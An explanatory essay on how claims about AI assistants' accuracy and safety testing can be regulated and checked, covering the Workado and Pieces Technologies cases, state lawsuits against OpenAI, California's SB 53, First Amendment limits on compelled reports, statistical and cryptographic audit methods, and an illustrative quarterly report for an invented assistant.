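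The students also tested the model on a mix of non-academic human and AI text. Their best accuracy was 74.5%, far below 98%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC's press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text and quoted an official who said it "did no better than a coin toss". But that figure is the share of AI texts the model caught, so the comparison roughly holds for catching AI text but not for judging all text. If both figures came from one test of 500 AI texts and 500 human texts, the model correctly classified 266 of the AI texts and 479 of the human texts. It would have wrongly labeled 21 human texts as AI, compared with about 250 for a coin toss.

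The evidence against Workado was public before the FTC acted. Anyone who knew which model the tool used could have read the students' results for free. The FTC's contribution was to connect those results to the advertisement.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges, and the order became final in August 2025. The company paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088. It may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has the evidence, and it has to keep that evidence, including:

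- the test plan and the reasons for the chosen methods and measures
- the test data, where it came from and how much of each kind it contains
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suits the way customers will use the product
- the statistical analysis, including tables of right and wrong results for each kind of text

Workado must also keep any tests and complaints that cast doubt on its claims. This helps guard against a company running ten tests and saving only the best one. Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement, and it must send the FTC sworn compliance reports, the first one year after the order and then annually for three years. FTC staff can require Workado to produce records within ten days and can pose as customers.

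The public gets very little of this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the Center also asked that Workado publish its detectors' performance on its website. The FTC declined both requests, saying the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were enough. These may deter Workado, but a customer who wants to check a new accuracy claim still has to trust the company or hope that the FTC checks it.

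### Pieces Technologies' 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need to know how Pieces distinguished "critical" from "severe" to learn anything from having both.

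Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If its claimed rate of at most 1 severe error in 100,000 applied to summaries, they would contain at most about 54 severe errors. A true rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 540.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces, an AI company. His office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports the state's allegation that the claims led four major Texas hospitals to give Pieces their patients' data.

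The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a set of promises that a company makes without a court finding that it broke the law. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must either clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. If it only discloses, Pieces could define a severe hallucination as an invented fact that injures a patient and keep advertising a rate of 1 in 100,000 without anybody checking the number. A hospital could at least see that this definition leaves out an invented allergy that a nurse caught in time.

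Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in the office's press release. Pieces clarified that the agreement was not a financial settlement, Healthcare Dive reports. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it after one.

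The public can't tell who was right. Pieces devised the metrics and calculated the rates. Texas investigated and concluded that the rates were "likely inaccurate," but it didn't give an error rate of its own. A hospital deciding whether to keep the software therefore can't tell whether investigators found more errors than Pieces admitted or decided only that Pieces had graded too few summaries to support such a low rate. Supporting it would take roughly 300,000 summaries without a single severe error.

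### Ten states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT is safe, can carry out complex tasks, and "goes through adequate safety testing". If Florida wins on the testing allegation, a court will have found a company's claim about how it tests its product deceptive.

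Florida's evidence about testing is about the 2024 launch of GPT-4o. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to a day before a Google release, cut months of safety testing to one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee who said that OpenAI planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

These allegations come from press reports. Florida says it makes every allegation, except those about the defendants' public statements, "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't know them first-hand. Much of the other evidence was also already public, including academic studies, OpenAI's own posts, and conversations quoted in private lawsuits. Readers can therefore check much of the evidence, but OpenAI's internal test records would be much better evidence of how long the testing took.

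Public evidence can also fit the charge poorly. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites the European broadcasters' finding that 45% of news answers had significant problems. That figure is an average for four assistants, and ChatGPT's own rate was at most 37%. OpenAI's lawyers will point out the difference, although even the lower rate would contradict an advertisement that promised reliable news.

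Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", citing dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. At that point, the claims by Florida and these eight states were pending in nine state courts.

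On 23 October, Texas became the tenth state to sue OpenAI. It wants a court-appointed expert to approve the company's new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). In September, Florida had asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Either remedy would go much further than the Workado order, which left Workado to test its own product.

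Ken Paxton, who brought the Texas suit, was running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). That connection is a reason to wait for the evidence, though it doesn't make the allegations false.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said outside experts review its policies and its model's behavior, nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. So OpenAI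 answered a charge of making unfounded assurances partly with another claim about its process, the outside review, and with two usage figures that only it can calculate.

The lawsuits could produce better evidence than either side has published. Parties to a lawsuit can demand emails, test results and testimony under oath, and Fortune (2026) reports that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI by June. But judges often let companies keep trade secrets under seal, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out in court. Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 cut short a trial over teenage social media addiction.

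### Why numbers are easier to attack

The cases against Workado and Pieces both concerned numerical claims. A regulator can ask for the test behind a claim such as "98% accurate", and if the company has none, the regulator doesn't need to prove the true figure. The FTC charged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and any one of these would have been enough to support the charge.

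The claim "We continually audit for inaccurate content" also needs substantiation, but a little evidence would be enough to support its literal meaning. A year of notes from an employee who reads ten answers a month could be sufficient. Courts also let sellers use "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, such as "the world's most helpful assistant".

| Claim | What a regulator could ask for | How a company could defend it |
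|---|---|---|
| "98% accurate" | A test on the kind of text customers submit | Produce the test |
| "Severe errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries" | The definition of "severe" and a very large graded sample | Produce both |
| "We audit 2,000 random answers every week" | Each week's sample and grades | Produce the records |
| "We continually audit for inaccurate content" | Evidence that audits take place | Produce a few reports and argue about "continually" |
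| "Safety is at the heart of what we do" | Evidence of what buyers take this to mean | Call it puffery |

Vague wording doesn't fully protect a company, because the FTC also looks at what an advertisement implies to a reasonable consumer, which it can test with surveys. If most users surveyed took "continually audit" to mean that staff check thousands of answers a week, the company would need evidence for that claim too. Establishing an implied claim takes more work than asking for a test report, and the company can dispute the survey's wording. The states suing OpenAI face a similar task when they argue that general statements about safety misled parents.

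A process claim is easier to challenge when it includes a number. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to research on controlling very advanced AI. Florida alleges, based on press reports, that the team doing this research got only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines. OpenAI can use the promise's terms to dispute how much was due by what date. But it dissolved the team within a year, and it would struggle to argue that the promise was too vague for OpenAI to have broken it.

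Enforcement therefore gives companies a reason to remove figures from their advertising. Workado, for example, told customers in an email required by the FTC that it had stopped claiming 98% accuracy and hoped they would use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". This is better than a false number, but it leaves customers without an accuracy figure. Similarly, LexisNexis defended its "hallucination-free" claim after the Stanford test by pointing out that it had promised this only for linked citations.

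Companies also have reasons to keep publishing figures. Hospitals and law firms ask for error rates before they buy, and a company with good tests can use them to win customers from a vaguer rival. OpenAI was still advertising percentage reductions in errors in August 2026, after Florida had sued. The pressure to be vague is probably strongest for consumer assistants, since people who use them for free rarely ask for evidence. Prosecuting companies for false figures doesn't stop them from publishing none, so a government that wants the figures has to require them.

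### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not make false statements about whether they follow it.

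This covers process claims directly. Suppose a large developer states that it tests every model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, then skips the test for one model to meet a deadline. The state attorney general could sue without showing that a customer relied on the statement or that the model was dangerous. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

However, the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If an assistant gave 200 people the wrong drug dose in separate conversations, more than 50 could be seriously injured and the harm could still fall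 outside the definition. A false claim about audits for inaccurate content would also fall outside it.

SB 53 also exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, which are common in a young science, but it also lets a developer with weak tests defend a wrong statement by arguing that nobody had better tests. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a researcher or customer who discovers a false statement has to persuade that office to act.

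The attorney general would still need evidence, and SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what it redacted and why. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the most likely source of evidence that a company skipped a test.

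### Compelled reports and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. This limit became a problem for AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year. Each company had to state whether and how its rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts it had flagged and acted on in each. The reports would have resembled those in the Santa Clara Principles, except that the state had chosen the categories, which were politically disputed.

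X Corp., the owner of X, sued to block the law. A trial judge declined to block it, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the category reports probably violated the First Amendment. California's attorney general had relied on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets governments require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. The Ninth Circuit found that the reports weren't commercial speech, such as advertising, because they made a company express a view on what counts as hate speech or disinformation. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling purpose and restrict speech as little as possible.

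The judges thought California could have asked for less, for example by requiring a company to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. In February 2025, California settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

Supporters of mandatory reports argue that purely factual disclosures can survive this ruling. A company can report how many answers its staff graded in June, for example, without taking a position on anything. In 2022, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld a Texas law that required platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year, treating the figures as factual disclosures under *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2024 because the lower courts hadn't analyzed the full reach of the Texas law and a similar one in Florida, so the question remains open.

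An error rate is harder to classify than a count of audits. Whether an answer gives the wrong dose of a common drug is a factual question that few people would call controversial, but labeling an answer about immigration "misinformation" could well be controversial. A law that made companies report a misinformation rate would look much like AB 587. A legislature would face less legal risk if it required companies to report the sample size, their own definition of an error and the number of answers that met it. Even then, a company could argue that *Zauderer* doesn't apply because a report to the state isn't advertising, even if its contents are purely factual.

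State disclosure laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing AI companies to disclose information.

A narrower law would apply the duty only to advertisements, as Texas did in its agreement with Pieces. Any company that advertises an accuracy figure would have to publish the definition, the sample and the grader next to it. Such a law would fit *Zauderer* best, since the disclosure corrects a possible misunderstanding of an advertisement. But a company could avoid the duty by going back to claims like "we continually audit". A legislature could partly close that gap by covering process claims too, for example by requiring a company that advertises audits to state how many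 answers it checked and how often.

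## Statistics and cryptography for checking a reported figure

A published error rate can be wrong because the sample was too small, because the grader made mistakes, because someone changed the records, or because customers now get a different model from the one the company tested. Auditors can guard against each problem with a calculation or a cryptographic tool, and several of the checks need only a calculator.

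### How many answers to grade

If an auditor grades n randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a true error rate of p, the chance of n error-free answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 error-free answers rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence.

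By the same rule, Pieces Technologies would need 300,000 error-free summaries to support its claim of 1 in 100,000. At two minutes each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of work for one person. If reviewers found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 summaries. They would also have to catch every error. If they caught only 80%, 300,000 reviews that found no errors would rule out only rates above 1 in 80,000.

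Showing that an error rate has changed takes more answers than most people expect. The number to grade in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 6% to 5%, n is about 8,150. With 1,000 answers per period, the chance of noticing that fall is only about 16%. A fall from 6% to 3% is much easier to notice and needs about 750 answers per period.

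The formula holds for independent answers. Ten answers from one conversation usually aren't independent, because an assistant that misunderstands a question at the start may repeat the mistake. If errors within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1, an auditor who took ten answers from each conversation would need nearly twice as many answers in total, about 15,500.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

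A grader can pass faulty answers and flag correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers it passes. Anyone who knows both can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. (They count correct answers instead of faulty ones, so their "sensitivity" corresponds to specificity here.)

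Suppose an AI grader flags 620 of 10,000 answers, or 6.2%, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true error rate is then 0.042 ÷ 0.78, or 5.4%, with a range of about 4.8% to 6.0% from sampling alone. If the specificity is 0.96, the same 620 flags imply a true rate of 2.9%. Correct answers far outnumber faulty ones, so this small drop in specificity raises the number of false alarms from about 190 of the 620 flags to about 390.

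The range of 4.8% to 6.0% treats the grader's error rates as known. In practice, somebody has to estimate them by running the grader on answers that people have already graded. Lee and colleagues add that uncertainty to the margin of error. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the margin is

1.96 × √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + r² × a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (a + b − 1)

where f is the flagged rate, r the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The people who test the grader use m₀ correct answers and m₁ faulty ones.

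If the grader is tested on 1,000 correct and 200 faulty answers, the range in the example widens to about 4.1% to 6.7%. Increasing the number of AI-graded answers from 10,000 to 100,000 would narrow it only to about 4.2% to 6.5%, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the grader's accuracy. A company that reports a very large AI-graded sample may therefore know its error rate no more precisely than one that paid people to test the grader properly.

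### How reliable AI graders are

Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With this grader, an assistant that is right 95% of the time would score 87%, and one that is right half the time would score 60%, so the gap between them would shrink from 45 points to 27.

Real graders can be much worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade two smaller models' answers to mathematics and biology exam questions. Fiedler measured the graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction formula. This measure is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.78 for the grader in the 5.4% example.

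The highest value Fiedler found was 0.67, for Gemma 4 31B grading one model's mathematics answers. The lowest was 0.09, for Mistral Large grading the other model's biology answers, and its margin of error included zero. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about eleven times larger, so the correction is useless for a grader that poor.

Mistral Large's value for biology was 0.38 when it graded the other model. A company that tests its grader once and reuses the result for each new assistant can therefore draw the wrong conclusion. For example, an old assistant might have a true error rate of 6% and its replacement 5%. The grader's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.98 for the old assistant and 0.96 for the new one, perhaps because the new one words its answers differently. The grader flags 6.7% of the old assistant's answers and 7.8% of the new one's. If the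 company corrects both figures with the old specificity, it gets 6.0% and 7.4%, so the new assistant appears worse when it is actually better. Fiedler found such a reversal in his biology data, with a margin of error that wrongly excluded the true result.

These results come from exam questions and from open models weaker than the best of late 2026. A grader that can search the web, like the one OpenAI used in August, should do better on factual questions. But Fiedler notes that researchers routinely publish AI graders' raw scores without a correction or margin of error, so readers often can't tell how good a particular grader is.

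Fiedler's simulations favor a method that relies less on the grader. People grade some of the current assistant's answers, and the AI grades those answers and many more. In its simplest form, the estimate is

people's error rate + (AI's rate on the larger set − AI's rate on the answers people graded)

Suppose people find errors in 5.5% of 1,000 answers. The AI grader flags 6.5% of the same answers, which is 1 percentage point too high, and 6.2% of 10,000 others. Subtracting that 1 point from 6.2% gives an estimated error rate of 5.2%. If the AI grader is as good as the one in the 5.4% example, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the human grades alone.

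Lee and colleagues prefer the 1978 formula because it can stay accurate when the human-graded answers cover a different mix of topics from the rest. An auditor who can draw both sets at random from the same month's logs gains little from this. Fiedler's warning about reusing old tests is more relevant to such an auditor, because companies replace their models often.

Both methods treat the human grades as correct. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. For answers like those, either method would only bring the AI's error rate closer to the one a particular panel would have found.

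### Catching altered records

An auditor who re-checks k randomly chosen records finds at least one altered record with probability

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

where a is the share of records that somebody altered. If the company altered 1% of them, re-checking 300 finds at least one with 95% probability. If it altered 0.1%, the probability is only 26%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 records to reach 95%.

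An auditor can therefore usually catch a large lie by checking a small random sample. Suppose a company graded 2,000 answers, found errors in 8% and wants to report 5%. It has to relabel 60 faulty answers as correct, or 3% of the records. An auditor who regrades 100 random records has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 60.

This works only if the company can't change its records after it learns which ones the auditor wants. A hash commitment prevents that. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The company publishes the hash of its records before the auditor picks any, and anyone can then confirm that the picked records belong to the file the company committed to.

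The company can prove that a record was in its file without handing over the whole file. It hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. It publishes only that final hash. To prove that one of a million records was included, it reveals that record and 20 hashes from the tree. It should add a secret random string to each record before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short record, such as "answer 512: correct", and confirm the guess by hashing it.

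The auditor should choose records with dice or some other source that the company can't predict. If the company could calculate the selection from the file's hash, it could try different versions of the file in private until the selection missed the altered records. With 1% of records altered and 300 checks, each version would have about a 5% chance of passing, so the company would need about 20 attempts on average.

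A company that commits to its records at the end of the quarter could already have deleted the unfavorable ones. If it publishes a hash of its logs every night, before anyone has graded the answers, it can't later remove the answers that turned out to be wrong. It could still leave conversations out of the log before hashing it.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A company can also commit to a model by publishing a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who can inspect the weights can then detect if the company later swaps the model. Outsiders usually can't inspect them, because the weights are among the company's most valuable secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can convince outsiders that a statement about the weights is true without revealing the weights.

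*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a company can prove a model's test score. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights and runs the model on the test. For each question, it produces a proof that weights with that hash gave the answer. It can then combine these proofs into one for the overall score. A customer who later doubts that an answer came from the tested model can ask for a proof with the same hash.

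In 2024, producing such a proof was far too slow for real assistants. For a language model with 250,000 parameters (individual weights), it took 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, per token (the word or part of a word that a model produces in one step). The technique has improved quickly since then. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof for a model of that size in 14 seconds on a laptop. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the zkLLM system produced a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes.

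On 2 November 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger demonstration, FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is that users can't check whether an answer came from the model a developer names, and a routing service could secretly substitute another to save money. The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

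*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 graphics processor can generate proofs for about 110 tokens per second. At that speed, proofs for 2,000 test questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about five hours. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. The overhead per processor was 72 to 94 times, relative to running the model normally.

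Proofs take so much computation that no company will prove every answer it gives. South and colleagues suggested that users or auditors challenge random answers afterwards, so that the company proves only those. The formula for altered records applies here too. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

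Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that competes with FlashProve and points out that a FlashProve proof, by default, confirms only the token that follows a text. This is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, but not for a paragraph of medical advice. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. Sable proves whole replies, including the point at which the model stopped. For a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters, it takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, so 2,000 such requests would cost $128. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

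A deeper limitation is that FlashProve and Sable both prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Companies run their models with rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of users. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. For two related models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests, so the loss of quality is small. But if a company serves the original and proves the whole-number version, the proof doesn't cover the answers its customers received.

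*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project by an independent researcher, tries to solve this by checking random pieces of the computation the provider really ran, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times the resources. The method may catch a provider that swaps in a much cheaper model, but it doesn't reliably show that an answer is exactly what the advertised model would have written. Song also excludes the truth of anything an outside tool returns, so a proof wouldn't cover a false web page that misled an assistant.

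Secure hardware is an older alternative. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the company loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secret. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The signed statement then goes into a public log. If the company also serves customers from such hardware, customers can check that their answers come from the model that got that score.

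Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a model of 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the 48-fold difference came from using a general-purpose processor, and they expect newer graphics processors with secure modes to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, so a certified score for one is a poor guide to the other. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on such chips.

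| System | Model tested | Reported speed or cost | Keeps the weights secret? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes | Far too slow for a commercial assistant |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | 8 billion, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Yes | Requires trust in the chip's maker |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use per token | 110 tokens per second; 72 to 94 times normal cost | Yes | Confirms one token by default; whole-number version |
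| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | No | Whole-number version |

A company could now prove a large model's score on a multiple-choice test at an affordable price. An error rate for free-text answers is harder to prove because somebody has to grade them. If an AI does the grading, the company would also have to prove the grader's work, and the grader could still be wrong.

### Checking which model customers get

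Outsiders can also look for a swapped model without any proof from the company. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service under test and one from a reference copy of the model. Even answers from the same model normally vary in wording. The test measures how often answers have the same token in the same position. If answers within each set match more often than answers from different sets, the two sets probably come from different models.

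With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77.4% of changes such as compression or hidden watermarks, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It distinguished unrelated models almost perfectly, but it detected only about three quarters of swaps between some close relatives in Meta's Llama family.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, while false alarms alone would have produced one or two. A difference doesn't prove that a service is worse or dishonest, since the provider may have made a mistake in its settings. But customers of those eleven services who relied on Meta's published scores were using a version of the model that Meta hadn't tested.

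*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to resellers of access to commercial models. It reports that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers statistically different from those of the official models. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest provider could recognize those prompts and send them to the real model.

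For a closed model such as the one behind ChatGPT, only the company has a reference copy. An auditor with inside access could save a few hundred answers from the model it evaluates and publish them with the prompts. Anyone could then compare them with the live product's answers. The prompts would have to avoid current events, because an assistant that searches the web will answer questions about them differently from week to week even if its model hasn't changed.

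### Fair samples, sensible definitions and complete logs

None of these tools proves that the company drew a fair sample, defined an error sensibly or kept complete logs. Suppose an assistant gives 900,000 typed answers in a month, with an error rate of 4%, and 100,000 spoken answers, with an error rate of 20%. Its overall error rate is 5.6%. If the company logs only the typed answers, it can commit to the log, let an auditor re-check any number of records, correct for the grader's errors and prove which model it used. Every check will succeed even though the reported rate will be 4% instead of 5.6%.

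An auditor can make sure the sample is fair by drawing it from the committed log herself, but she can't sample answers that the log omits. To test whether the log is complete, she could ask the assistant 300 questions through ordinary accounts, some typed and some spoken, and then look for them in the log. If all 300 are there, the rule of three suggests that less than 1% of similar conversations are missing. The test works only if the company can't recognize her accounts, and it covers only the kinds of conversation she tried. Ruling out deliberate omissions entirely would take something like the two highest AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet technically feasible.

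No calculation can show that a company's definition of an error is sensible. A company could prove that its assistant names capital cities correctly 99% of the time, and a patient would still not know how often it gets drug doses right. South and colleagues concede that a certified score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Someone who understands the subject has to read the questions and the definition of an error, so the company has to publish both.

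## A report on an AI assistant that outsiders could check

"We continually audit for inaccurate content" becomes checkable once it contains numbers and dates that can turn out to be wrong. Suppose a company sells an invented assistant called Wren. It could replace the sentence with this:

> Every week, we draw at least 750 of Wren's factual answers at random and grade them against our published definition of an error. From January to March 2027, fewer than 7% of Wren's factual answers contained an error. We fix at least 90% of confirmed dangerous errors within seven days.

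The company would break its promise about sampling if a single week had 700 graded answers. An error rate of 8% would refute the claim about accuracy, and dated repair records would show whether the company met its deadline.

The company picked 7% because its estimate in the example below is 5.4%, with a range of 4.1% to 6.7%. It couldn't honestly advertise "fewer than 6%", since the true rate might be 6.5%.

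### Where the parts come from

Most parts of this report come from earlier work. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor asked companies to define each kind of harmful output and count it in a sample. Bommasani and colleagues wanted someone other than the company to choose the items, and Brundage and colleagues wanted audit findings to expire when conditions change. The complaints system follows *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), and the rules on notice and appeal follow the Santa Clara Principles.

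Two other templates cover some of the same topics. Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, an industry framework, deals only with child sexual exploitation. Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for digital technology and media, has designed a voluntary "chatbot info card" and filled in a sample for a fictional chatbot, TalkPAL. Companies can complete the card without publishing any numerical scores. Some reporting is compulsory. California, for example, requires it for companion chatbots, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* (2025).

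The Wren report's combination of these parts is original, as are its test for a completed fix, its pass mark for the audit and its list of events that void the report. Nobody has tried the whole design on a real assistant.

### A specimen quarterly report

All the figures are illustrative.

| Field | Wren, January to March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Answers covered | 400 million answers with at least one factual statement, typed or spoken, in 14 languages. Left out: 30 million to users who opted out of review and 5 million about images |
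| Definition of an error | A reliable source available that day contradicts a statement, a cited page doesn't support it, or the answer omits a warning the reader needs to stay safe. *Minor*: wouldn't change a decision. *Major*: misleads on the main point. *Dangerous*: could cause injury, serious financial loss or a lost vote |
| Sampling plan | 10,000 random answers, about 770 a week, with each language and topic in proportion to its use. People also grade 500 extra answers for each of 12 small languages and high-risk topics |
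| Grader | A named AI model with web search and published instructions. In a test on answers from the same quarter, it passed 98% of 1,000 correct answers and caught 80% of 200 faulty ones |
| Estimate | 5.4% of answers contain an error (95% range 4.1% to 6.7%): 3.2% minor, 1.9% major, 0.3% dangerous. Extra samples: medicine 8.0% (5.9% to 10.7%), Finnish 11.0% (8.5% to 14.0%). Wren declined another 3% of factual questions |
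| Total answers affected | About 22 million (16 to 27 million), of which about 1.1 million dangerous |
| Time to correction | The company fixed 119 of 140 confirmed dangerous errors within seven days (85%) and missed its 90% target |
| Complaints and appeals | 52,000 complaints about accuracy, 14,000 upheld; 2,600 appeals against rejections, 520 successful |
| Changes since the last report | New default model on 1 January. The definition now includes missing safety warnings. Last quarter's rate was 6.0% under the old definition and 6.6% under the new one |
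| Auditor's conclusion | Reasonable assurance on the sampling and accuracy claims; correction claim not met. The auditor's graders found errors in 116 of 2,000 answers (5.8%; range 4.9% to 6.9%). Another 38 had faults that Wren's definition doesn't count |

The AI grader flagged 6.2% of the sample, and correcting for its false alarms and misses gives the 5.4% figure. Specialists sorted the 200 faulty test answers by severity and found only ten dangerous ones. With so few, the true number of dangerous answers could easily be half or almost twice the 1.1 million in the table.

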